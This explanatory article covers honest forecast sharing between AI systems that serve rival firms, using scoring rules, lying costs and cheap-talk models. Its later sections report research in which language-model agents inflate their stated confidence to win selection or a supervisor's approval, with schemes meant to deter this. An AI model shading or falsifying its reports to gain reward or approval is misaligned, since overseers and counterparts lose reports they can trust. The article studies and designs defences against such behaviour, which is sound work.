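# Honest forecast sharing between AI systems that serve rivals

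## Two forecasters working for rivals

In honest forecast sharing, forecasters working for rival companies tell each other their true probability estimates. One company's forecasting system may put the chance of a strong sales season at 80 percent while a competitor's system, working from other data, puts it at 40 percent. Each could probably improve its estimate by learning the other's. But the company that receives an estimate will also act on it, e.g. by building up stock or cutting its price, and those actions change what the other company earns. This gives each forecaster a reason to report the number that would most help its own company if the rival believed it, which may not be its true estimate.

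Economists and statisticians have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly among human experts, traders and firms. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that forecast and act for a principal, meaning the person, firm or state whose interests the forecaster serves.

### AI forecasters and agents in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals do. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus, a platform on which people and programs answer questions about future events, pitted a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's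 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy on its benchmark the institute could not distinguish from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Most of the leading systems are specialised products, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail them by only about six months.

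Much of this skill seems to depend on what a system can look up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025 on prediction-market questions, giving them only the question text. On events after their training data ended, the four Claude models had an average squared error of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast at the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, not much worse. The six models' errors were also correlated, at 0.62 on average. Two rivals who rent similar models may therefore have little to learn from each other's general judgment. They are more likely to differ in private information, such as sales records, test results or a client's own plans, which a principal may well prefer to hide or distort.

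AI agents have begun to trade and bargain for people and companies with opposed interests. Customers of the investing app Public can let agents trade on real-world events through the prediction market Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Companies use agents to negotiate supplier contracts (PYMNTS, 2026, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents represented both sides in haggling over the belongings of 69 employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Parallel runs gave some employees a weaker model, and those employees got worse prices without noticing. What such an agent owes the other side is still unsettled. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law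 firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

### Beliefs, reports and stakes

A forecaster's *belief*, p, is the probability it assigns to an event. Its *report*, r, is the probability it announces. The report is *honest* when r = p. An honest report need not be accurate. A forecaster that believes and announces 0.7 has reported honestly even if the event does not happen or better evidence would have supported 0.3.

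A language model can produce one number in its private working and another in a message, so it may be unclear which is its belief. A practical test is to treat the number that guides its decisions for its own principal as the belief. If a purchasing agent orders stock as though strong demand were 80 percent likely but tells a competitor 40 percent, then 80 percent is its belief and 40 percent is its report.

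The *outside stake* is what the forecaster or its principal gains or loses from the rival's reaction to the report, apart from any reward for accuracy. A manufacturer that tells a competitor how large next year's market will be has a considerable outside stake, while a weather service whose listeners only decide whether to carry an umbrella has almost none. *Shading* means reporting something different from what the forecaster believes in order to influence the rival, whether by a small adjustment or an outright lie.

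In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the *sender* has information and makes a report, and the *receiver* hears the report and then acts. Here A is the sender and B is the receiver. In a real exchange each would do both, but one direction at a time is easier to follow.

### The two-firm example

Firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price depends on the strength of demand, a, and on how much the two firms put on the market:

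price = a − (units A sells + units B sells)

Demand is strong (a = 120) or weak (a = 60) with equal probability. A's forecaster knows which, and B's does not. The firms choose their quantities at the same time, and each tries to earn as much as it can.

In the first case, both know a. If B sells q units, A earns x(a − q − x) from selling x units. The factors x and a − q − x add up to a − q, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so A earns the most by selling (a − q)/2 units. The same rule holds for B. Each firm does the best it can given the other's sales only if both sell a/3 units. In a strong market, each sells 40 units at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. In a weak one, each sells 20 units at a price of 20 and earns 400.

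Now suppose that a is 120, but A's forecaster reports 60 and B believes it. B sells 20 units and expects A to do the same. A knows that a is 120, so it sells (120 − 20)/2 = 50. The price is then 120 − 70 = 50, so A earns 2,500 and B earns 1,000. Each would have earned 1,600 if the report had been honest, so the lie gains A 900 and costs B 600. Customers also lose, since they pay 50 per unit instead of 40.

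| Actual a | a as B believes it | B sells | A sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 120 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 400 |

The bottom row shows the opposite lie, in which demand is weak and A tells B it is strong. If B believes this, it floods the market and A's earnings fall from 400 to 100, so A has no reason to tell this lie. A wants B to expect weak demand whether demand is actually strong or weak.

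A can also understate demand only slightly. Let r be the reported probability that demand is strong. If B trusts the report, it plans for average demand of 60 + 60r and puts a third of that, 20 + 20r units, on the market. If A's forecaster is certain of strong demand but reports 0.8 instead of 1, B sells 36 units, A sells 42, and A earns 1,764, which is 164 more than it would earn with an honest report. This gain is much smaller than the 900 A gets from reporting 0, but the lie is far harder to detect, because a forecaster that gave an 80 percent chance to an event that then happened appears accurate.

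### Equilibrium and incentive compatibility

A gains the 900 only if B believes the lie. If B's forecaster understands A's position, it can see that A would like to report weak demand in either market, so it has little reason to believe such a report.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is not an equilibrium for A to always report the truth and B to always believe the report, because A gains 900 by misreporting whenever demand is strong. It is also not an equilibrium for A to always report 60 and B to always believe it. B would hear the same number in both markets, learn nothing from it, and do better by returning to even odds.

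An arrangement is *incentive-compatible* if it makes honest reporting each party's best choice. The arrangement includes everything surrounding the report that affects what the parties earn, such as payments for accuracy, penalties, the evidence that must accompany a claim, and the prospect of dealing with each other again. The two-firm example as it stands has none of these features, and honest reporting is not A's best choice.

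Incentive compatibility depends on the arrangement, not on the forecaster's character. A developer might train an AI system never to state a probability other than its belief, and that system would report honestly in the two-firm example even though a false report could earn its principal 900 more in a strong market. But the principal could still earn that 900 by switching to a system without that training, provided B kept trusting the reports. B would therefore need to know which system was reporting, and under whose instructions, before it could safely rely on either system's honesty.

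### False, vague and missing reports

Exchange between rivals can break down without anyone telling a lie, and the different ways of failing do different damage.

A false report can leave the receiver worse off than no report at all. Suppose A's forecaster never reports anything, in strong markets or weak ones. B then plans for even odds and sells 30 units. If demand turns out to be strong, A sells 45, the price is 45, and B earns 1,350. That is less than the 1,600 B would have earned with the truth, but well above the 1,000 it earns after believing the lie. (Whether A also prefers the truth to silence is a separate question, and B's advantage does not settle it.)

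A vague report is true but leaves out detail that the sender has. Suppose A's forecaster is 90 percent sure of strong demand but announces only that strong demand is "more likely than not". B might reasonably read the phrase as a probability between 50 and 100 percent, plan for 75 percent, and sell 35 units, when the exact figure would have led it to sell 38. Vagueness is hard to punish because the report is true, and because a forecaster with poor evidence may have nothing more precise to offer, and the two cases look the same from outside.

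A's forecaster can withhold everything it knows by staying silent, but only if it does so consistently. If it spoke up in weak markets and stayed silent in strong ones, B would soon take silence as a sign of strong demand. A therefore has to stay silent in both cases, even though it would like B to know when demand is weak.

A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. A fine for inaccurate numbers discourages false reports, but a forecaster can avoid the fine by giving no number. Requiring an exact probability rules out vague phrases, but the forecaster can still report a probability it does not believe.

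### What disciplines a message

Whether B can rely on A's report depends more on what happens to A if the report is misleading than on how it is worded. "Strong demand, 80 percent" may be an idle remark in one setting and a large financial commitment in another.

*Cheap talk* is communication that costs nothing, binds no one and cannot be verified, such as an unrecorded chat between two purchasing agents before they place their orders. A faces no consequences if its forecaster sends a false forecast this way. Cheap talk can still be true, and a sender that wants the receiver to be well informed has no motive to send a false message, but A's forecaster does have one.

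Evidence that B can check works differently, because it protects B before B acts. A's forecaster might include signed customer orders with its report, and if B can confirm that the orders are genuine, B can use them to refute a false claim of weak demand. Documents can establish how many orders came in last month, but estimating a probability for next season from those orders takes judgment, and no document proves that the forecaster really believes the estimate it reports. A can also choose which documents to show.

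A *later score* ties a reward to how well the report matches what happens. It needs no documents, only an outcome that everyone can eventually observe, such as the price in the two-firm example. After the believed lie, B has sold 20 units and sees a price of 50. No quantity that A could have sold would produce that price in a weak market, so B can work out that a was 120 and that the report was false. The outcome proves much less when the report is a probability between 0 and 100 percent. Events to which an honest forecaster gives 20 percent should still happen about one time in five, so when one does, that doesn't show that the forecaster lied. A score therefore has to give honest reporting a higher reward on average, though on any single occasion an honest forecaster may do badly and a dishonest one well. The reward must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from lying. An amount that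 would be ample for a disinterested forecaster may be far too small for A, whose principal stands to gain 900 from being believed.

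## Proper scoring rules when the forecaster has an outside stake

A score calculated after the outcome is known rewards honesty only if it uses a suitable formula. Suppose A's forecaster gives strong demand a 70 percent chance, and A earns 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome y, which is 1 if demand is strong and 0 if it is weak. An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.7 in a strong market and 0.3 in a weak one, or 0.58 on average. A report of 1 earns 1 in a strong market and 0 in a weak one, or 0.70 on average. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming certainty whenever it thinks one outcome is more likely, even though the payment appears to reward accuracy.

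A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts so that a forecaster expects the highest reward when it reports what it believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952. Weather forecasters often measure skill by rescaling a score against a baseline forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that the rescaled score is generally improper even when the original was proper.

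### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is 1 − (r − y)², which differs from the payment above only in squaring the error. A forecaster with belief p expects y to be 1 with probability p, so its expected score for reporting r is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief. The last term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so a misreport lowers the expected score by that amount. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.79 for an honest report, 0.75 for a report of 0.9 and 0.70 for a report of 1.

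The expected penalty for a misreport grows with the square of its size, so small misreports are penalized very little. Moving a report ten percentage points away from the forecaster's true belief adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and moving it one point adds 0.0001. Most of the problems in the rest of this section result from this.

The *logarithmic score* is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), also peaks at r = p. The two scores differ most near 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.4 when p is 0.5 lowers the expected score by as much as reporting 0.01 when p is 0.11. Under the logarithmic score, the first report lowers it by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.17. A forecaster that reports 0 for an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

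Multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive number s, or adding a fixed sum to it, does not change which report maximizes the expected score. The payer can therefore choose how much money depends on the forecast, and whether to reward good forecasts or penalize bad ones. Below, s is this multiplier, so under the Brier score, reporting r when one believes p lowers the expected payment by s(r − p)².

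### The curve behind every proper score

Every proper score can be built from a function G(p), the expected score of a forecaster that believes an event has probability p and reports p. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at p = 1.

The straight line that touches the curve at the report r gives the score. Its height at p = 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it does not. At r = 0.7, the line touches the Brier curve at a height of 0.79 and has a slope of 0.4. It therefore reaches 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.51 at p = 0, which are the Brier scores for a report of 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this picture, known as the Savage representation, perhaps the best way to think about proper scores.

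The picture also shows why honesty is optimal. If a forecaster believes p but reports r, its expected score is the height of r's line at p. If the curve is *convex* (bends upward everywhere), each line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting p, whose line touches the curve there. The gap between the curve and r's line at p is the expected score it loses by misreporting. For a forecaster that believes 0.5 and reports 0.7, the curve is at 0.75 and the line is at 0.71, so the gap is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between belief and report.

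The converse also holds. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a regular score is proper if and only if some convex function generates it in this way, and strictly proper if and only if that function is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches. (Regular scores are finite, except that a forecaster may take an infinite loss when an outcome they ruled out happens.) *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the result for events with a finite number of outcomes to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. A designer can therefore increase the expected loss from lying in one region by bending the curve sharply there. But whether the curve bends smoothly or has a kink, its slope changes by only a finite number of dollars per point, and an outside stake can be larger.

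### What the guarantee assumes

All of this assumes that the score is the forecaster's only payoff. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, objects that this assumption is plainly false in many settings, because the person asking for the forecast will act on it and the expert cares what they do. The assumption is still common in work on AI. Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, proves that under a family of scores a supervisor might use, an AI system that maximises its expected score does best by reporting honestly, whatever its private information. Lovén leaves systems with other incentives out of scope.

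The guarantee fails for A's forecaster because its principal has an outside stake. How badly it fails depends on whether A's outside gain rises gradually with the report or jumps at some point. The score should at least depend on something B's reaction cannot change. In the two-firm example, that is the strength of demand rather than the price, which moves with B's sales.

### A stake that rises steadily

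Suppose that B takes the report at face value and that A's outside gain is kr, so that each extra point of reported probability is worth the same amount. Leaving out the parts that A cannot influence, A chooses r to maximise

kr − s(r − p)²

Raising the report slightly brings in k per unit and costs 2s(r − p) per unit. A keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at

r = p + k/(2s)

With k = 20 and s = 100, A adds ten points to every forecast. If A wants B to have a low estimate, k is negative and A subtracts instead. Doubling the size of the score halves the shift, but no finite score removes it, because the first small shift away from the truth barely lowers A's expected score, while A gains k per unit of shift.

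If B knows k and s, it can subtract the ten points and recover A's belief. A still adds them, because each extra point in its report raises B's corrected estimate by a point. If A believes 0.6, it reports 0.7 and loses 100 × 0.1² = 1 in expected score, yet B's estimate is still 0.6. Reporting honestly would not solve this for A, because B would read a report of 0.6 as 0.5.

The fixed correction works only for the Brier score, because its curvature is constant. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that when the outside payoff is linear in the reported probability, every reader can recover the forecaster's belief from a Brier-scored forecast using one published constant. Under other scores, the stake shifts the forecast by an amount that depends on the belief, so a reader has to know both the score and the stake to recover the belief.

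The correction fails near the ends of the scale. No report can exceed 1, so forecasters with beliefs of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 all report 1, and B cannot tell them apart. Reports below 0.1 would convert to negative probabilities. The correction also fails if B does not know the stake. If k might be 0 or 40, A's shift might be zero or twenty points, and a report of 0.6 could come from a belief of 0.6 or 0.4. B could try to estimate the shift from past outcomes, but Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number of forecasts it needs grows with the inverse square of the shift. Detecting a two-point shift takes about a hundred times as many forecasts as detecting a twenty-point one.

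### Lying costs

Economists have studied the same problem without the scores. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) considers a sender that knows a number between 0 and 1, wants the receiver to believe that it is higher, and bears a cost that grows faster and faster with the size of the lie. The cost might come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. One of Kartik's examples is a cost equal to the square of the lie's size, which is the cost that a Brier score imposes.

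In the equilibria that Kartik examines, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claim. The receiver is right on average, so the sender incurs a penalty for lying without misleading the receiver. Senders with low numbers still reveal them exactly, because each number leads to a different inflated message. Senders with high numbers cannot all do this, because there is a highest possible message, so different numbers share the messages near the top. Some sharing remains however large the penalty for lying is, although reports come close to the truth as the penalty grows.

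The bunching occurs because the reported number has a ceiling. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a number that has no upper limit, such as a share price. Every sender can then exaggerate by its own amount, and a receiver that understands the pattern recovers the truth completely. Probabilities have a ceiling, so Kartik's bounded model is the better guide for forecasts.

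Kartik and colleagues also include receivers who believe what they hear and who, unlike sophisticated receivers, lose by acting on the inflated figure. They therefore see a case for requiring banks to separate their analysts from the colleagues who profit from the analysts' recommendations. A similar rule for A would separate its forecaster from the people who set its prices, but B would need to be able to verify the separation.

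### Shading in the two-firm example

In the two-firm example, A's belief is 1 when demand is strong (a = 120). A trusting B sells 20 + 20r units, so A sells 50 − 10r and earns (50 − 10r)². Writing x for the amount of shading, 1 − r, A's market earnings are

(40 + 10x)² = 1,600 + 800x + 100x²

Suppose a Brier penalty subtracts sx² from this. The best amount of shading is then x = 400/(s − 100) when s is above 500. When s is 500 or less, A reports 0.

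| Size of score, s | A's best report | B sells | A earns in the market | Penalty | Net gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 20 | 2,500 | 500 | 400 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,025 | 225 | 200 |
| 4,100 | 0.9 | 38 | 1,681 | 41 | 40 |
| 40,100 | 0.99 | 39.8 | 1,608 | 4 | 4 |

At s = 900, the penalty for the outright lie cancels the 900 that A gains from it, but a report of 0.5 still leaves A 200 better off. Even at s = 4,100, more than two and a half times what A earns in an honest market, A shades its report by ten points. Reducing the shading to one point requires s = 40,100.

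A much smaller s would be enough if B did not take A's reports at face value. If B knows that A's forecaster always puts the probability of strong demand at either 0 or 1, it can treat every report above 0 as meaning strong demand. Shading by a few points then gains A nothing. Only a report of 0 would help A, and any s above 900 makes that unprofitable. This would not work if the forecaster's belief could lie between 0 and 1, because B could not tell whether a report of 0.9 was honest or shaded.

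For these in-between beliefs, if B trusts A's report, A does best to report a probability that is 200(1 + p)/(s − 100) below its true belief p. At s = 4,100, A reports 42.5 percent when it believes 50 percent, and it reports 0 whenever its belief is below about 5 percent.

Large scores also expose honest forecasters to financial risk. At s = 4,100, an honest report of 0.8 brings a penalty of 164 if demand is strong and 2,624 if it is weak. A fixed fee could cover the average penalty, but the two outcomes would still differ by 2,460. With that belief, A expects to earn only 1,296 in the market. If A's principal dislikes risk, this gap creates a new reason to misreport, since moving the report toward 0.5 narrows it.

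### A stake that jumps at a threshold

Many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose B is deciding whether to open in a city where A already sells. Entry is worthwhile for B if the probability of strong demand is above 0.5, and A gains L if B stays out. A's gain now depends only on whether the report keeps B out.

If A's belief is a distance d above the threshold, a lie just large enough to keep B out costs sd² in expected score. It pays whenever

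L > sd²

With L = 4 and s = 100, the forecaster gains by misreporting any belief up to 0.2 above the threshold. If it believes 0.6, it will report 0.5, and B will stay out of a market it should have entered. Multiplying s by 100 shrinks this range to 0.02, but for any finite s, the forecaster still gains by lying about beliefs close enough to the threshold. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* for AI agents that compete to be selected based on their stated confidence.

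These lies can be smaller than the ones a steady stake produces, but they affect B's decision more. In the steady case, a two-point lie moves B's sales by a fraction of a unit, while here it can determine whether B opens at all. But B loses little from a lie that works only when the true probability is close to its threshold, because B is nearly indifferent there.

B could keep its threshold secret or randomise its decision, and Boutilier considers both. If the threshold were secret, A would not know how far it had to lie. If B entered with a probability that rose gradually with the report, a small lie would change that probability only slightly. Secrecy weakens the incentive to lie without removing it. Randomising can remove most of it, but B must then sometimes make a decision it believes is wrong.

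### Paying for the stake

Boutilier's main proposal is to cancel the stake directly. The example is a company's head of strategy, who asks the head of a division how likely it is that a new product will sell. The division gains influence if the company develops the product, so its head has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier would pay the expert

(a proper score for the report) − (the expert's benefit from the decision that the report leads to)

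The payment deducts the amount the expert gains from the decision. This leaves only the proper score, so honesty is again the expert's best choice. In the entry example, A would pay L whenever its report kept B out. If the deduction is exact, the score no longer has to outweigh an outside stake, so even a very small s is enough.

Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for an expert with a stake in the decision is a score generated by a convex function, minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The designer can choose any convex function and does not have to reveal how the decision depends on the report. It can announce the score and promise to subtract whatever the expert gains from the decision it makes, as long as the expert can check afterwards which decision that was.

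Getting the expert to take part is harder. A might refuse to forecast, hoping that B would stay out anyway and A would keep its L. To ensure that A takes part whatever it expects B to do, the payments must leave an honest A at least as well off as it would be under the decision it most wants B to make. In the entry example, A must end up with at least L on average, even when its honest report brings B into the market. Boutilier observes that the payments are largest when the two sides' interests directly conflict, and advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are small, or whom they can require to answer.

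The rule also requires the designer to know the expert's benefit. If the designer knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the designer always picks the same point in each range, such as the middle. If the gain is at most δ and the designer uses a Brier score of size s, the expert has no reason to misstate its probability by more than √(δ/s), because a larger lie would lower its expected score by more than δ. For δ = 1 and s = 100, that limit is ten percentage points. Misstatements matter most near the decision threshold, so Boutilier suggests a score whose curve bends most sharply there.

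### Moving the threshold

Lovén and Tarkoma show that B can make the right decision without honest reports. They consider a supervisor that lets an AI agent act on its own if the agent's stated chance of success is high enough. The agent earns a proper score for this forecast and also values permission to act. The supervisor cannot change the score or charge for permission. It can only choose which reports to approve, and it must announce its rule in advance.

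In one worked case, the supervisor benefits from approving an agent whose chance of success is above 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, measured in units of its Brier score. An agent will therefore overstate its chance of success by up to 0.3, the square root of 0.09, to gain approval, so the supervisor should approve only reports of 0.7 or more. An agent that believes its chance is exactly 0.4 gains nothing by lying. Agents with better prospects report at least 0.7 and are approved, while those with worse prospects would lose more by lying than they would gain from approval, so they report honestly. The supervisor approves the same agents as it would if it could see their beliefs.

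The same method works in reverse for a rival that wants to discourage action. Suppose B should enter if the probability is above 0.5, and L/s = 0.04, so A is willing to lie by up to 0.2. B announces that it will stay out only if the report is 0.3 or less.

| A's belief | A's best report | Cost of the lie | Gain from the lie | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none | none | stays out |
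| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01s | 0.04s | stays out |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | none (a lie to 0.3 would cost 0.09s) | none | enters |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | none (a lie to 0.3 would cost 0.25s) | none | enters |

B makes the right decision in every row, although the report in the second row is false. All beliefs from 0.3 up to 0.5 lead to a report of 0.3, so B learns that it should stay out but not how close the decision was. That is enough for a decision about entry, but not for the two-firm example, where B uses the probability to choose a quantity. Lovén and Tarkoma similarly distinguish decisions that need only a correct yes or no from uses that need the number itself, such as averaging several forecasts or setting an insurance premium.

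The method works for any strictly proper score and any distribution of A's beliefs, but B has to commit to its rule. If A reports 0.4, B may be tempted to take the report at face value and stay out despite its rule. If A expected B to do this, A would report 0.4 even with beliefs up to 0.6, and B would stay out of markets it should enter.

B also has to know the ratio L/s. If it assumes 0.04 when the true ratio is 0.09, forecasters with beliefs up to 0.6 will report 0.3 and keep B out. If the true ratio is 0.01, it isn't worthwhile for a forecaster that believes 0.45 to report 0.3. It will report 0.45, and B will enter when it should have stayed out.

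The method fails when the stake is very large. With a threshold of 0.5, the biggest lie a borderline forecaster can tell is to report 0 instead of 0.5, which lowers its expected score by 0.25s. If L is greater than that, no cutoff separates the cases. B can then stay out only after a report of 0, and only some of the time. For example, if L/s is 0.5, B would stay out with probability one half after a report of 0. This reduces the expected prize to 0.25s, but B enters half of the markets it should avoid.

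Boutilier's payments would give B honest reports in these cases. But according to Lovén and Tarkoma, the payments would not lead to better decisions than the moved threshold does if the stake is small enough for the threshold to work.

### Who would pay, and who would reveal the stake

Both remedies were designed for a decision-maker and an expert who do not compete. Between rivals, it is unclear who would fund the payments. In the two-firm example, the truth is worth only 600 to B, so B would lose money by paying A the 900 that A would earn by lying. Customers would also gain 750 in consumer surplus (the most they would have paid minus what they do pay) from the truth. A body acting for both B and the customers could therefore afford the payment, but someone would have to set up such a body.

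Alternatively, A could pay a penalty when its report helps it. The penalty could come from a deposit A makes, so no one else would need to contribute. But A has no reason to give up its advantage over B unless it gets something in return, such as B's forecasts. Whether that exchange is worthwhile for both sides depends on their market rather than on the score.

Getting A to reveal its stake truthfully is a second reporting problem. A will understate L if it has to pay L whenever B stays out, and overstate L if B has to compensate A when B enters. The true figure depends on A's costs, margins and plans, which are among the things A least wants B to know. Boutilier expects a head of strategy to have at least a rough idea of what a division stands to gain. As a competitor, B probably has a rougher idea, and it cannot order A to show its accounts.

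The two firms could also pay each other according to whose forecast was better, through a contest or a wager. That needs no outside money but creates new incentives, including incentives to collude.

### An experiment with AI agents

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exploit these gaps. In their experiment, six AI agents searched for web content to answer a query, and a coordinator used the two agents that stated the highest confidence. In each group, two agents ran Qwen3-8B, two ran Qwen3-4B and two ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers recorded each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence over 200 queries, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different rewards.

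When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher on average than when they were asked a second time with no reward. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8 percent reported a number above the cutoff. Adding a Brier score cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of these agents still crossed the cutoff. The measurements are noisy, since agents with no reward for changing their answers still changed them by 0.185 on average. But this noise does not explain the crossings, because none of the agents that started below the cutoff crossed it without a reward.

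The score was also too small to make honesty optimal. Selection was worth 1 and the Brier score had a size of 1, so by the threshold formula almost any lie that secured selection was worth telling. Agents that stayed below the cutoff gave up a higher payoff, and it would be risky to rely on them to do so. When agents had the other agents' reports and a calculator listing the expected payoff of each possible report, the share crossing the cutoff under the Brier score was 75.3 percent.

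The researchers then tried two ways of cancelling the stake. The first was Boutilier's compensation. The second was their own method, *audited pivot scoring*, which adds two things to compensation:

- A selected agent earns credit if its answer turns out to be useful.
- The agent pays for the value that the coordinator loses by not using the agent it displaced, judged by that agent's report.

Suppose three agents honestly report beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for two places of equal value. If the third agent raises its report to just above 0.6, it takes the second agent's place. It expects a credit of 0.5 and pays 0.6, so the lie costs it 0.1 in addition to the lost score. With compensation alone, it would lose only about 0.01 in score. Both methods make honesty optimal, but charging for places increases the loss when an agent that calculates imprecisely tells a lie that changes who gets a place.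 To save effort, the coordinator checks only a random sample of answers and scales up the payments for those it checks.

Agents with the calculator behaved very differently under these rules:

| Reward, with a calculator | Average gap between report and initial belief | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
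| With compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The agents made the final choice, and the calculator did not mark the best report, but picking the highest number from a list is much easier than working out why honest reporting gives the highest payoff. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether compensation makes agents honest when they lack the calculator, so the result applies to systems that can compute their payoffs or have a tool that does.

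Their guarantee also rests on assumptions that suit a coordinator and its own agents better than two rivals. It assumes that the agents care only about average payoffs in the current round, that the choice of which answers to check does not depend on the reports, and that the coordinator controls the benefit of selection and knows its exact size. The method does not address collusion or outside benefits, and it does not ensure that the payments balance. In the web task, checking one answer in ten instead of all of them made payments about 15 times as variable.

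The researchers tested the assumption about the benefit in a simulation where a program always chose the most profitable report. When the benefit was known exactly, both methods selected the right agents in the right order every time. When the estimate of the benefit was off by 5 percent, audited pivot scoring did so 46.5 percent of the time and compensation alone did so about 15 percent of the time. A's benefit from misleading B is profit in a market that no coordinator controls, and an estimate within 5 percent would be a good one for B.

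## What unpaid and unverifiable messages can convey

Scores and compensation are often impractical between rivals, so A's forecaster may just send B a number. This is cheap talk, but B may still learn something from it if B knows what A wants and can work out when A would send each message.

There is always an equilibrium in which B ignores every message. A then has no reason to make its messages informative, and B is right to ignore uninformative messages. Game theorists call this *babbling*. Whether any better equilibrium exists depends on how A's interests differ from B's.

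### A small, known bias

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its most common version, A knows a number p that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Here p can be A's belief that demand will be strong. B hears a message from A and then chooses an action a, such as the share of its shops that will stock the product. The payoffs are

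B: −(a − p)²

A: −(a − p − b)²

B wants its action to equal p, while A wants it to equal p + b. Both sides know the bias, b.

Suppose A's forecast is p, but A wants B to believe the probability is p + b, where b is 0.1. If B takes A's reports at face value, A reports p + 0.1. If B learns to subtract 0.1, A reports p + 0.2, and so on. Under a Brier score this escalation stops, because each further exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last. Cheap talk has no such penalty, so exact reports can't be an equilibrium.

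A report can be believable because it is vague, even though vagueness looked like a defect in the earlier examples. Suppose A says only whether p is below or above 0.3. B's best action is the middle of the reported range, so it chooses 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". If A believes p is 0.2, it would like B to choose 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If A believes p is 0.35, it would like B to choose 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above".

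The cut has to be in the right place. Take two neighbouring intervals with lengths L₁ and L₂ that meet at a cut c. B's two actions are the midpoints, c − L₁/2 and c + L₂/2. When A's belief is exactly c, it must be indifferent between them. If it preferred the upper one, it would also prefer the upper one with a belief just below c, and would lie. Its ideal action, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between B's two actions:

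(c + b) − (c − L₁/2) = (c + L₂/2) − (c + b)

This simplifies to

L₂ = L₁ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1). They have to fill the whole scale, so this sum equals 1 and

L = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N

L must be positive, so the maximum number of intervals is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

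With b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so only two fit, and the first has length 0.3. With b = 0.04, it is 0.96 for four intervals, just under 1, so four fit, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. Once b reaches 1/4, even two intervals don't fit, and only babbling remains.

| Bias, b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | B's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
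| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

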